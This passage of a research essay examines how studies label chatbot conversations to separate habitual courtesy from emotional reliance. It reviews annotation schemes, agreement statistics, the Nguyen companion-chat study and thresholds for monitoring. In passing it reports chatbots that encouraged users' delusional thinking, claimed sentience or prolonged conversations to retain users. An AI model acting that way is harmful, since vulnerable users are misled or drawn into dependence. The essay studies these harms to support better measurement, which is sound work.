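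The taarof results are only indirect evidence about emotional reliance. About a quarter of the scenarios tested whether a model could recognize ritual in someone else's words, while the rest required it to start or continue the ritual. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) also notes that the benchmark covers one specific kind of interaction in one culture. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The weakness was also fairly easy to reduce with additional training, which raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 79.5% on test scenarios that called for taarof, close to the score of native speakers.

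*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), a newer Persian benchmark, found a different weakness in seven small open models. It tested them on pairs of scenarios about 81 customs and superstitions, where a person follows the custom in one scenario and breaks it in the other. Gemma 3, one of the better models on factual questions, accepted 92% of the correct behavior but rejected only 31% of the violations. A model with this bias toward approval could accept both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. On average, the seven models answered 77% of factual questions correctly, but only 55% of questions that required applying a custom to a situation.

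A model that approved of everything would get a perfect score on a test that included only correct behavior. In the same way, a model that labeled every "love you" as ritual would make no mistakes on a thousand accountants, so a fair test of ritual warmth has to include people like the man, whose messages use the same words.

### Whether the choice is a false one

A good-night may be both ritual and reliance, just as a family dinner can be both a custom and a comfort. If Malinowski was right that people form bonds by repeating rituals, a couple who say good night every evening are building a bond as well as following a convention. Sharma and colleagues list a "pleasant ritual" as a sign of mild attachment, so in their scheme the same habit can be both a ritual and the start of a bond. The label could also become wrong over time if a habit turns into a need.

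This objection seems right about the labels, since ritual warmth and emotional reliance can occur together, as they do in the man's good-night. But he still differs from the accountant. It is more useful to ask whether the person has come to need the ritual. A ritual can then be comforting without being a problem, and the answer can change over time.

Researchers know little about how often a harmless ritual becomes a need, and many people may say good night to a chatbot for years without coming to need it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, notes that less is known about how users themselves describe the progression from support to dependence.

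The question also has limits. Doing without something is a matter of degree, as with the anxious user who can manage with breathing exercises but finds it harder. Many things that are good for people are also hard to do without. A woman whose husband goes into the hospital may sleep badly for weeks, but nobody would call her marriage an unhealthy dependence because of that. The man's sleeplessness is more worrying because he has also stopped calling his friend, and he might have nobody else to say good night to if the chatbot shut down.

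## How conversations are labelled for ritual and for reliance

Researchers can't ask every user whether they could skip saying good night, so large studies rely on labels that annotators or models attach to what people type. Linguists and computer scientists label dialogue acts, the things people do by speaking, such as greeting, asking or thanking. Psychologists and AI safety researchers label emotional use, such as affection, loneliness or dependence. The two groups have worked mostly apart. Linguists' labels cover the accountant's thanks but not the man's need, while labels for emotional use often leave out social acts like thanking.

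### Labels for what a message does

The international standard for labeling dialogue acts is ISO 24617-2, published in 2012 and revised in 2020. A group led by the Dutch linguist Harry Bunt developed it. An annotator first divides a conversation into functional segments, the shortest stretches that do something. "Thanks, bye" has two segments, a thanks and a goodbye. The annotator then labels what each segment does and which dimension of the conversation it belongs to. The dimensions include the task, taking turns, showing that one has understood, and correcting a slip of the tongue.

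Social obligations have a separate dimension, with labels for greetings, self-introductions, apologies, thanks and goodbyes. These labels come in pairs, such as one for the first goodbye and one for the reply, much like the adjacency pairs of Schegloff and Sacks. Annotators can also add a contact management dimension from DIT++, an earlier scheme by Bunt on which the standard builds. It covers checks such as "Hello? Are you still there?" and replies confirming that someone is.

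These two dimensions roughly match Zuckerman's two senses of "phatic", which are talk that builds rapport and talk that opens or tests a connection. The match is closer for contact than for rapport, because people often thank someone out of obligation, without wanting to be closer to them. Small talk also has no label of its own. An annotator can label "It's raining again" as giving information, but must then decide whether the user said it for the task or to be sociable. Žegarac and Clark's theory is hard to turn into a measurement because it requires the same guess about purpose.

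The standard allows several labels on one segment, which fits Jakobson's view that almost every message has more than one function. If a user types "Great, thanks" after an answer, the annotator can record both that the user thanked the chatbot and that the user accepted the answer, without deciding which was the real purpose.

Annotators would still give the accountant's message and the man's the same labels, for thanks and a goodbye. They may add a note about the emotion a speaker shows, but the standard has no label for someone who will lie awake without a reply. Annotators have mostly used schemes like this on conversations where the speakers are unlikely to rely on each other emotionally, such as those in which one person guides another around a map.

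### Labels for emotional use

OpenAI's researchers built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 questions about a conversation that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Jason Phang and colleagues describe it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Five of the questions concern the conversation as a whole and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. For potential dependence, the conversation only has to contain a hint that the user depends on the model for emotional validation or support. This kind of dependence is closer to emotional reliance than to overreliance.

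The other 20 questions are narrower. Twelve concern the user's messages, six the chatbot's, and two an exchange between them.

| Classifier | Whose words | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate language | User's | Affection or appreciation, such as "Thank you for being here" |
| Trust in support | User's | "I can always rely on you" |
| Eagerness for future interactions | User's | "Can't wait to talk to you again tomorrow" |
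| Seeking support | User's | Actively looking for comfort or emotional support |
| Fear of addiction | User's | Saying that one is afraid of becoming addicted |
| Pet name | Chatbot's | "Honey", "sweetie", "baby" |
| Relationship title | Both | Asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" or "husband" |

The wording for affectionate language covers both appreciation and affection, and its examples include "You're a great friend". Messages from a polite user and a fond one can therefore both be labelled "yes".

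The order of the questions offers some protection against this. The model answers a narrow question only if it has answered "yes" to a related broad one, and otherwise the answer counts as "no". In two hours of tax formulas, the model would probably find no loneliness or dependence, so the accountant's "love you" wouldn't count as affection. But the model may also miss the man, because his whole conversation is eight words long and the instructions allow the model to answer "no" to an extremely short message if it lacks the information to decide.

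Phang and colleagues used the tool to make about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. They looked most closely at some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode who spoke mainly English. Each had ranked among the 1,000 busiest users of that mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth of users triggered a given classifier regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth may include different people each time.

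Because of this concentration, an average over all users would be a poor guide to the people a monitor is looking for. The top tenth talked affectionately, sought support or shared problems more often than others, but they weren't necessarily dependent, and some may have benefited from these conversations.

There is little evidence that the classifiers work. The researchers checked each one against a small internal set of examples and give no accuracy figure. They describe the results as statistics about patterns of use rather than precise judgments of single conversations. Their one outside check used survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, along with several narrow ones, including those for affection and seeking support. The labels therefore do match something users report about themselves, but only friendship.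 A later version of the tool has 53 classifiers, each with its own validation set, but the researchers ran it only on conversations from their randomized trial.

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, separates affection from harm more deliberately. They used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They treat attachment and dependency as "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but aren't a form of it. A conversation can therefore rate high for attachment and have no disempowerment potential. Higher ratings on the amplifying factors mostly went with more disempowerment potential, which is some evidence that they are worth recording.

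One pattern in that study involves very little courtesy. Users asked the chatbot, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, and apparently sent its messages almost word for word. A dialogue-act annotator would record a long series of requests, and a search for affection toward the chatbot might find nothing. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

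Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Developers therefore can't use approval ratings to check whether such labels are right.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 users, 391,562 messages in all. In each case, the user or a family member reported psychological harm, and the log contained signs of delusional thinking, often encouraged by the chatbot. From reading the logs, the team developed 28 codes, such as a user expressing isolation, a chatbot claiming to be sentient, or either side expressing romantic interest or "platonic affinity", meaning a non-romantic bond. A language model then applied the codes to every message.

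All 19 users expressed platonic affinity at some point. This doesn't show that affinity is a warning sign, because the study has no comparison group of people who came to no harm, and many of them may express it too. The researchers say that their codes describe what happened in these logs and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. Neither their bibliography nor that of Phang and colleagues includes ISO 24617-2.

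Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created the labels in *INTIMA* to test chatbots rather than to study users. They read 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI and drew up a list of behaviors, 31 of which they used in the test. The list includes naming the chatbot, expressing loneliness or love, and preferring the chatbot to people. Language models then wrote 368 test messages showing these behaviors. A model labels each chatbot's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither.

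None of the 31 behaviors is plain courtesy. The sample message for "love" begins with gratitude, but it is worrying because the user then says "you're the only one who truly understands me". Like OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the benchmark may therefore miss a chatbot that lectures users for saying thanks. Similarly, the labels for replies treat follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way of retaining the user, but the interviewer who asks "Considering what?" about an elderly patient's health also prolongs the conversation.

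### Where a thank-you belongs

These schemes disagree most clearly about how to label a simple thank-you. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates. Their codebook includes a category called "Appreciation or Gratitude", which it describes as "parasocial maintenance moves", and the first example is "ok thank you!"

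"Parasocial" is a term from the 1950s for the one-sided bond people can form with someone they know only through the media, such as a television presenter. A student who makes a parasocial maintenance move is keeping up such a bond with ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers call the students' thanks "relational politeness", which means only that the students treated the program with the courtesy due to a conversation partner. Other annotators would label the thanks differently or not label them at all.

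| Scheme | Probable label for "ok thank you!" after an ordinary task |
|---|---|
| ISO 24617-2 | Thanks, and perhaps acceptance of the answer |
| Ammari and colleagues, codebook | Gratitude, described as parasocial maintenance |
| Ammari and colleagues, findings | Relational politeness |
| EmoClassifiersV1 | None, because the broad questions would get a "no" |
| Moore and colleagues | None, because it is a routine pleasantry |
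| *Who's in Charge?* | No attachment |
| INTIMA | No matching behavior |

The data give hardly any support to the parasocial label, although thanking ChatGPT could create a small tie of the kind Malinowski described. A search of the messages found "thank you" or "thanks" only 31 times, less than once per student over roughly a year, which is probably too rare to keep up a friendship. The students also tended to be polite when they made an important request or when ChatGPT had just made a mistake. One of them, after several wrong answers and an apology, reassured it with "there is no issue tho", which looks more like ordinary tact than devotion.

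The codebook also notes that the wider category containing gratitude was among the strongest predictors that students would use ChatGPT less. That category also includes frustration and confusion, so gratitude may have had nothing to do with the result. Still, messages that maintain a relationship should, if anything, predict more use.

The deeper problem is that the label combines an observation, that the student said thanks, with an explanation, that the student was maintaining a bond. The explanation is a hypothesis that would have to be tested. If a later study counts the messages labeled parasocial and reports that students show signs of attachment to ChatGPT, it will be counting good manners as attachment only because the label defines them that way. The old dependency questionnaire that Ryan and colleagues criticized had a similar fault.

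Moore and colleagues avoid this by excluding "routine social pleasantries that would be exchanged between strangers" from their definition of platonic affinity, unless the pleasantries meaningfully indicate a relationship. People thank strangers and wish them a good day, so this is a sensible standard, and an annotator can apply it without guessing what the user feels.

The exclusion helps less with the accountant's full message, since few people say "love you" to a stranger. An annotator who followed the rule strictly might well choose the code for romantic interest instead. But the accountant says "love you" to her family from habit, which is a third case that the rule doesn't cover. An exclusion for courtesy would need to mention set phrases that people exchange with those close to them. This is harder to write, because dependent users use the same phrases.

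### Messages, conversations and people

The schemes also apply their labels to units of different sizes. A functional segment can be a single word. Moore and colleagues label one message at a time and show the annotator the three messages before it. Sharma and colleagues rate a whole conversation, the largest unit they could use because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Dependence, though, has to be judged over weeks or months of a person's life, so somebody has to combine the smaller labels to assess it.

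A common method is to flag a conversation if any message in it gets the label, which makes false flags more likely in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100. A conversation with ten such messages has about a 10% chance of a false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but one with 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who talk to a chatbot at length would look more emotional even if they weren't.

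Phang and colleagues noticed this bias and worked out a correction. Instead of asking whether any message has a flag, they ask how likely it is that a random sample of the messages would include one with a flag. For a conversation with N messages, of which m have a flag, and a sample of K messages, the score is:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A conversation with 100 messages and one flag, sampled ten messages at a time, gets a score of 0.10 instead of 1. When the researchers applied the correction to the conversations from their trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others', but the overall pattern stayed similar.

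They described each person by the share of that person's conversations that a classifier flagged. This would help identify the man if he used the chatbot only to say good night and every good-night was flagged, because his share would be 100%. But if he also had 400 conversations about work, his 40 good-nights would make up only 9% of the total, even though he would need the ritual just as badly. A count of flagged days or consecutive nights would identify him better, but it would also pick out the night nurse.

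Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time and fitted a line to each person's daily rate for each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. A rising line is closer than any single label to what is needed to monitor dependence, because it can show that a habit is changing, but it doesn't reveal the reason. The researchers note that they knew too little about these users to separate the chatbot's effect from that of events in their lives.

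Annotators who label small units can also miss what a ritual means. One user in the delusional-spirals study invented a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that the chatbot was still the same one. The user's exchanges with it became increasingly ritualized, and the user came to believe that it was building them a special new AI system. An annotator following ISO 24617-2 could correctly label those words as a greeting, perhaps with a contact check, but would have to read the whole history to learn what the greeting was for. Reading three earlier messages might not help, in logs where a single conversation could run to 5,067 messages.

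### When annotators disagree

Annotators will sometimes disagree about how to label warm messages, however careful the definitions are. Research teams handle this disagreement in different ways, and some methods make the labels look more certain than they are.

Moore and colleagues publish the most detail. Three members of the team independently judged each of 560 messages, and their agreement was 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The model's agreement with their majority judgment was 0.566. Both figures are respectable for such a subjective task, but they are averages over very different codes.

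| Code | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and majority |
|---|---|---|
| User says they feel alone or cut off | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.856 | 0.800 |
| User expresses a non-romantic bond | 0.508 | 0.364 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 0.399 | 0.600 |
| Chatbot expresses a non-romantic bond | 0.111 | 0.028 |

The team judged only 20 messages for each code, so the figures are rough, but the gap in agreement is wide. People agree about loneliness when a user says "I have no one to talk to", but they agree much less about whether a friendly message expresses a bond. The codes most relevant to ritual warmth are among the least reliable in the inventory.

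The lowest figure comes from 20 chatbot messages. The model gave the majority's answer for 13 of them, or 65%, but chance alone would have produced 64% agreement, given how often the model and the majority each answered "yes". In one message that caused disagreement, the chatbot had written "Roger that, Commander Data", which the researchers on reflection did not consider a reference to a relationship.

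When labeling messages for a user's non-romantic bond, the model found all five that the majority had labeled but also flagged seven that the majority had not. One of those seven seems to be a complaint that the user no longer knows what to believe from the chatbot. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to read.

Ammari and colleagues had two researchers code a sample of messages, and the team met weekly to resolve disagreements by discussion. They then had GPT-4o label the full set and compared its labels with human judgments on 100 messages from each of the five main categories. Kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. These figures measure agreement on broad categories, such as seeking information or interacting with ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the model could distinguish gratitude from humor or frustration within a category.

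Discussion among coders improves a codebook, but it can also hide the most informative cases. When a student wrote "yo chatgpt i am wildly unhappy", one coder labeled the message as frustration and the other as addressing the program like a person. After discussion, the team labeled it "Humor or Anthropomorphism". The student may well have been joking. But someone searching the labels for signs of distress would not find this message, or learn that one coder had read it as frustration.

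The team's instructions to GPT-4o made this worse by allowing only one label per message. When a student asked for an email to a professor and mentioned struggling with their mental health, the coders could label only one of the two, and they chose the email request. ISO 24617-2 would at least have let them label the request and the disclosure separately.

A third method is to have several models vote. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee and colleagues used a single model to judge each reply. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people gradually disclose more to chatbots, reuses the INTIMA labels but has three models as judges. Each judge rates a behavior as low, medium or high, and the most common rating is used. In about 1.57% of cases, all three ratings differed and a fourth model decided.

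That percentage is a poor measure of agreement because it leaves out every case in which two judges outvoted the third, and because it depends on how often the judges use each rating. If three judges rated the replies at random without reading them, choosing "low" 88% of the time, "medium" 8% and "high" 4%, all three would choose different ratings in about 1.7% of cases (6 × 0.88 × 0.08 × 0.04), nearly the same as the published figure. The real judges surely did better than that, but the rate of three-way splits can't show it, so kappa would be more informative.

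When people disagree about whether a message is ritual or reliance, it would often be better to record the disagreement than to settle it. If two of three careful readers call "I missed you" a pleasantry, the message is ambiguous, and recording the two-to-one vote preserves that ambiguity. A developer could then train a classifier to be less confident about such messages. The "unsure" option in EmoClassifiersV1 similarly lets a single judge record uncertainty.

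### One conversation with both kinds of label

An annotator can use both kinds of label on the same conversation. Suppose a woman opens a chatbot at eleven in the evening and types "Hey, you there?" It greets her. She asks it to shorten an email to her landlord, then thanks it and adds that she had been dreading the email all day. The chatbot says it is glad to help. She then writes that talking to it is the only thing that calms her down lately, and says good night.

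An annotator could divide her messages into segments and give each one a label for its dialogue act and another for emotional use.

| Her words | Dialogue act | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey," | Greeting | None |
| "you there?" | Contact check, probably also part of the greeting | None |
| "Can you make this email shorter?" | Request | None |
| "Perfect, thank you!" | Acceptance of the answer; thanks | None |
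| "I was dreading that one all day." | Giving information | Shares a feeling |
| "Talking to you is the only thing that calms me down lately." | Giving information | Emotional reliance; possibly exclusive |
| "Night," | Goodbye | None |
| "talk tomorrow!" | Goodbye | Unsure |

The only clear evidence of reliance is the sentence in which she says that she uses the chatbot to calm herself. That is emotional reliance by definition, not a courtesy. "The only thing" suggests that she may have no other source of comfort, but she could have meant it loosely. Nothing in the conversation shows that she has lost control or that the habit is hurting her, so the annotator should not label it as overreliance.

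"Talk tomorrow!" is harder to label. It would be a conventional goodbye after a conversation that was only about an email. Here it follows a statement of need, and she may be counting on tomorrow's conversation. "Unsure" is a better label than "none" or "reliance", because a second annotator could reasonably choose either.

The annotator should not go back and relabel "Hey" or "thank you" as signs of reliance after the woman's last message shows that she relies on the chatbot, even though that message makes the whole conversation look different. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to treat greetings and thanks as evidence of reliance, and would then flag the accountant. Keeping separate columns for ritual and reliance prevents this, because the woman's thanks stay labelled as ritual whatever else she says.

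The labels for the whole conversation can then follow from the segments. Ritual and emotional reliance are both present, while overreliance remains unknown. A single-label scheme would have to discard either ritual or emotional reliance. The flag-any-message method would record the reliance but not where it occurs, so a reviewer would have to search for the sentence that caused the flag.

The annotator would need more evidence to label the woman herself. If she mentions the next evening that she forgot to log on because her sister was visiting, the annotator can rule out the strictest reading of "the only thing". If she writes that she tried to go a night without the chatbot and couldn't sleep, the annotator has a reason to consider overreliance, and can add it to her record without changing the labels on her earlier greetings and goodbyes.

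## One study that tried to separate the two in companion chats

An annotator who records courtesy, reliance and harm separately can check how often they occur together. Nguyen and colleagues came close to doing this with chats from Replika and Character.AI. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks has separate sets of codes for behaviors related to overreliance and for relational harm, but no code for ritual. However, its most widespread overreliance code, "genuine companion", excludes "casual politeness", so annotators repeatedly had to decide whether a warm message was more than polite.

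### The chats and the codes

The chats came from an earlier project, *How AI Companionship Develops*, in which Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American adults who used one of the two apps. The researchers paid $15 extra to anyone who shared their chat history. Of the 167 people who did, Nguyen's team left out the 37 who sent only screenshots. After removing pure storytelling, the team had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Donors contributed an average of 439 turns, but the median was 47.

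To write the overreliance codes, the team screened about 600 papers on how people depend on AI and kept 44. From these it drew 14 behaviors that an annotator could see in a message without guessing at the user's psychological state. A separate search produced 69 papers on harm in relationships between people and between people and AI. The team used these to write 35 codes for harm to the user, to a particular relationship, and to the user's wider social life.

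| Overreliance code | What the user does | Labels | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share private life | Discloses something personally meaningful | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort, or says it has brought relief | 178 | 16 |
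| Emotional deference | Lets it judge feelings or important personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Role adherence distress | Is upset when it departs from its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Shows a change of mood caused by its words or tone | 32 | 9 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
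| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by what it does | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says that it understands or supports them as no person does | 16 | 5 |
| Feel less alone | Says that it fills a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| No need to talk to others | Says that it makes them want human company less | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Reports trouble stopping and keeps coming back | 1 | 1 |

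Three to five team members independently read each transcript and could give a message several labels. They then reviewed all the labels together and could dispute them. A label stayed only if a majority supported it.

### What the prevalence figures count

At least one overreliance code appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%). Five transcripts contained 61% of those 1,243 messages, and the median across the 72 transcripts was four.

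The 63% is not the share of users who were overreliant, because 62% of the labels are for sharing private life or treating the chatbot as a companion. People can do either without it being compulsive, exclusive or damaging to their autonomy. For example, a woman who tells a chatbot that her parents are fighting, and then phones her brother about it, would get a label.

The codes for exclusivity, not needing other people, and compulsive return are much closer to overreliance. Together they account for 22 of the 1,711 labels and occur in at most 11 transcripts, or 10%. Adding emotional deference, which concerns autonomy, raises the maximum to 24 transcripts, or 21%. The researchers say that no single behavior establishes dependence or harm. The study's 63% figure mostly shows how often people confide in a companion app or treat it as company, which is what many of them use it for.

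### How well the annotators agreed

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also allows the number of annotators to vary. They could calculate it for 36 codes, with a median of 0.76. The median for the overreliance codes alone was 0.73. The other 13 codes, all for harm, had no confirmed cases.

By a common rule, which *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* also uses, an alpha of at least 0.8 is good and one of at least 0.667 is acceptable. Two of the 14 overreliance codes have a good alpha and nine have an acceptable one. The three that fall short are distress after conflict, no need to talk to others, and compulsive return.

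Annotators' agreement on "genuine companion" was 0.725. That looks better than the 0.508 that Moore and colleagues reported for a user's non-romantic bond, although the two teams used different chats, definitions and statistics. All five annotators were co-authors who had practiced together on five transcripts, so outsiders with only the written definitions might agree less.

The agreement figures probably don't cover every message. Annotators gave the same label for compulsive return only 56% of the time, but the code had just one confirmed case among 12,726 messages. If they had judged all of those messages, they would have agreed almost every time that it was absent. The percentage must therefore come from a much smaller set, perhaps the messages that at least one annotator had flagged. If alpha comes from the same set, it measures agreement about messages already singled out, and shows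 less about whether annotators would notice the same ones.

### Companion or good manners

To get the "genuine companion" label, a user has to treat the chatbot as a "socially meaningful relational partner" rather than just a tool, such as by expressing affection or concern for it or attributing feelings or experiences to it. Casual politeness and clearly bounded role-play don't count.

The exclusion is sensible but hard to apply. It's easy to tell that "Thanks, that works" is politeness and that "You're not just an app to me" is something more. The accountant's "love you" is harder to label because it expresses affection, which the definition includes, but she says it from habit, which is a reason to exclude it. The man sends the same message, and even a correct label would show only that he treats the chatbot as a companion, not that he can't sleep without its answer.

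Role-play causes a similar problem. One user who got the label had asked a chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences. On an app full of invented characters, the user may just have been playing a game.

"Genuine companion" was the most widespread code, appearing in 58 of the 114 transcripts and in 80.6% of those with any overreliance code.

The team also tested whether language models could apply the codes. It used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, to avoid sending such private chats to an outside company. Each model labelled whether a code applied to a given message, with up to five messages before it and five after as context. The team tried prompts with and without examples, with and without reasoning before the answer, and also combined the three models' votes. This made 24 set-ups for each code.

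It scored each set-up by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The test included four messages without the code for every message with it. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 would be 0.33.

Half of the messages without the code had a different overreliance code, which made them harder to rule out, and the other half had none. The team used the same mix for every code because common behaviors would otherwise seem easier to detect than rare ones. In the actual chats, only about one user message in 28 had the "genuine companion" label, so precision would be lower in ordinary use.

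Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 codes had at least one satisfactory detector. For "genuine companion", the best was Gemma with randomly chosen examples, which had a precision of 0.626 and a recall of 0.791:

2 × 0.626 × 0.791 / (0.626 + 0.791) ≈ 0.70

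Given 100 messages with the code and 400 without it, this detector would find 79 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 47 of the 400. It only just passed, and the other 23 set-ups failed. The team chose the best set-up using the same messages it used to report the score, so the detector would probably do slightly worse on new chats.

This was the lowest passing score for any code. The researchers suggest that affection and concern for a chatbot can resemble ordinary social language. The models seem to have used different thresholds. Without examples or reasoning, Kimi found only 31% of the cases, but about 75% of its flags were correct. Gemma found 75% of the cases, and 64% of its flags were correct. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low score, because they agreed slightly less about sharing private life (0.710), yet the best detector for that code had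 an F1 of 0.848.

Still, the test can't confirm that courtesy caused the errors. Many of the messages without any code may have contained no greeting or thanks, so a detector could rule them out without recognizing politeness. A more direct test would use only warm messages and have the models separate those that annotators had judged casual politeness from those with the companion label. The F1 score from that test would be a much better measure of whether a model could recognize the accountant's good-night as ritual.

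Some of the higher scores are less impressive than they look. One detector for "feel less alone" had a perfect score, but recall for that code was always 0, 0.5 or 1, as it would be if the test included only two true cases. The score of 0.957 for exclusivity claims is based on somewhat more cases, and such claims may be easier to detect because users state them outright. No set-up found any cases of compulsive return or of not needing to talk to others, two of the three codes closest to the definition of overreliance. But these two codes were also the rarest, so there were almost no cases to find.

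### Thanks, dependence and harm

Harm codes appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), each from a different person. The most frequent were negative emotions, with 37 labels, and dependency, with 19. Annotators were supposed to apply a harm code only if the chatbot or the user's relationship with it had contributed to the bad outcome, not if the user was just describing trouble elsewhere.

At least 60 of the 72 transcripts with an overreliance code had no harm code. This supports the researchers' view that these behaviors aren't necessarily harmful, though users may have suffered harm they never mentioned to the chatbot.

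The cases where both kinds of code appeared are harder to interpret because some of the definitions overlap. The behavior "emotional dependence" means relying on the AI for emotional support, comfort or relief. The harm "dependency" means relying on it for emotional or practical support, care or guidance, with the note that this may become a problem if it is excessive or reduces autonomy. An annotator who sees a user repeatedly seek comfort could apply both. Emotional dependence co-occurred with harm 25 times, most often with dependency (11 times). Some of that association probably comes from the wording of the codes.

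The woman who thanked Lexa for making her feel better shows how courtesy can become part of this evidence. The researchers quote her thanks twice, first to illustrate dependency and attachment, and later as an expression of "reliance on and gratitude for" Lexa's support. Her other messages make reliance plausible. But while the companion code excludes casual politeness, the published definition of emotional dependence has no similar exception. The researchers also paraphrased the quotations to protect privacy, so readers can't check how conventional her original words were.

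Other harm labels seem to record pain that a conversation brought up but may not have caused. One user found a chatbot called Hush comforting and told it they hadn't realized how lonely they were. A woman discussing her infidelity with a dating-coach chatbot asked why she always felt like crying when she talked about it. A good friend might have prompted either remark, and few people would say the friend had done harm.

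The relationship itself seems more directly responsible in the case of a woman who treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner. After it expressed continuous support and admiration for her, she said she felt very guilty for not making more time for it. She also said it had helped keep her alive, so calling the relationship just "harmful" or "harmless" would leave out half of her account.

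The five most common overreliance codes differ in how often they occurred with harm.

| Overreliance code | Labels | Co-occurrences with harm | Co-occurrences per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Share private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Parasocial trust | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Emotional deference | 87 | 20 | 23 |

"Genuine companion" co-occurs with harm most often, but mainly because annotators used that code so often. Adjusted for how often each code was used, harm occurred almost four times as often with emotional deference as with "genuine companion". One user, for example, told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly. A monitor might therefore learn more from users who let the chatbot make their decisions than from users who are affectionate. But all these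 co-occurrences come from 12 people, and one or two with long chat histories could account for much of the difference.

### Whether patterns are better evidence

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patterns matter more than single signals. For example, they suggest that treating a chatbot as a companion may be a more informative sign of risk if it recurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. The inference is reasonable because "genuine companion" appeared in at least 46 transcripts with no harm code, so a monitor that acted on it alone would flag many users without apparent harm.

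However, the study doesn't test whether combinations predict harm better than single behaviors do. The team closely read the 12 transcripts that contained harm, which can't show how often the same combinations occur without it. Transcript length also matters, because someone who sends 2,000 messages has far more chances than someone who sends 20 to show several of the behaviors and to mention feeling bad.

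Recurrence was especially hard to see because only 63 donors' records had usable timestamps. Half of those histories spanned roughly two and a half hours (0.1 days) or less, although a few much longer ones raised the average to 92 days. The median number of sessions was two.

Hwang and colleagues describe the donated records differently. They report that 139 of the 167 donors provided data covering more than a month, which leaves only 28 with shorter records. But if the median among 63 people is 0.1 days, at least 32 of them had histories of about 0.1 days or less. The two teams may have measured the spans differently, or the exported files may have kept only some of the dates. Until someone explains the difference, it isn't safe to assume that most of these transcripts follow a relationship over time.

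This may be one reason why compulsive return appeared only once. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed behavior that shows only across sessions. Users' survey answers also suggest that the chats reveal little of such behavior. Hwang and colleagues asked users whether they would become restless or troubled if they couldn't use their companion. The average on such questions was 3.5 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a fair number of the 303 respondents must have scored well above the middle of the scale. Expecting to feel restless is closer to compulsion than most of what the annotators found, though it is not the same as being unable to stop. Comparing the labels on each donor's chats with that donor's survey answers would test the codes more directly than agreement among annotators can.

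Even where reliance and harm appear together, the transcripts don't show which came first. The researchers say their data can't establish causes or show that these behaviors reliably predict harm, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Such studies are feasible. When Hwang and colleagues had people chat with a generic chatbot once a week, about three-quarters were still taking part in the fourth week. A longer study of people using their own companion apps could record what the man and the night nurse each do on a night when the chatbot is unavailable.

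## What each kind of error costs and where to set the threshold

Developers have to choose a monitor's threshold before anyone finishes such a study. The threshold is the probability of unhealthy dependence at which the system steps in. A lower threshold reaches more people like the man who can't sleep, but it also disturbs more people like the accountant. The best threshold depends on how rare dependence is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

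### Why most flags would be wrong

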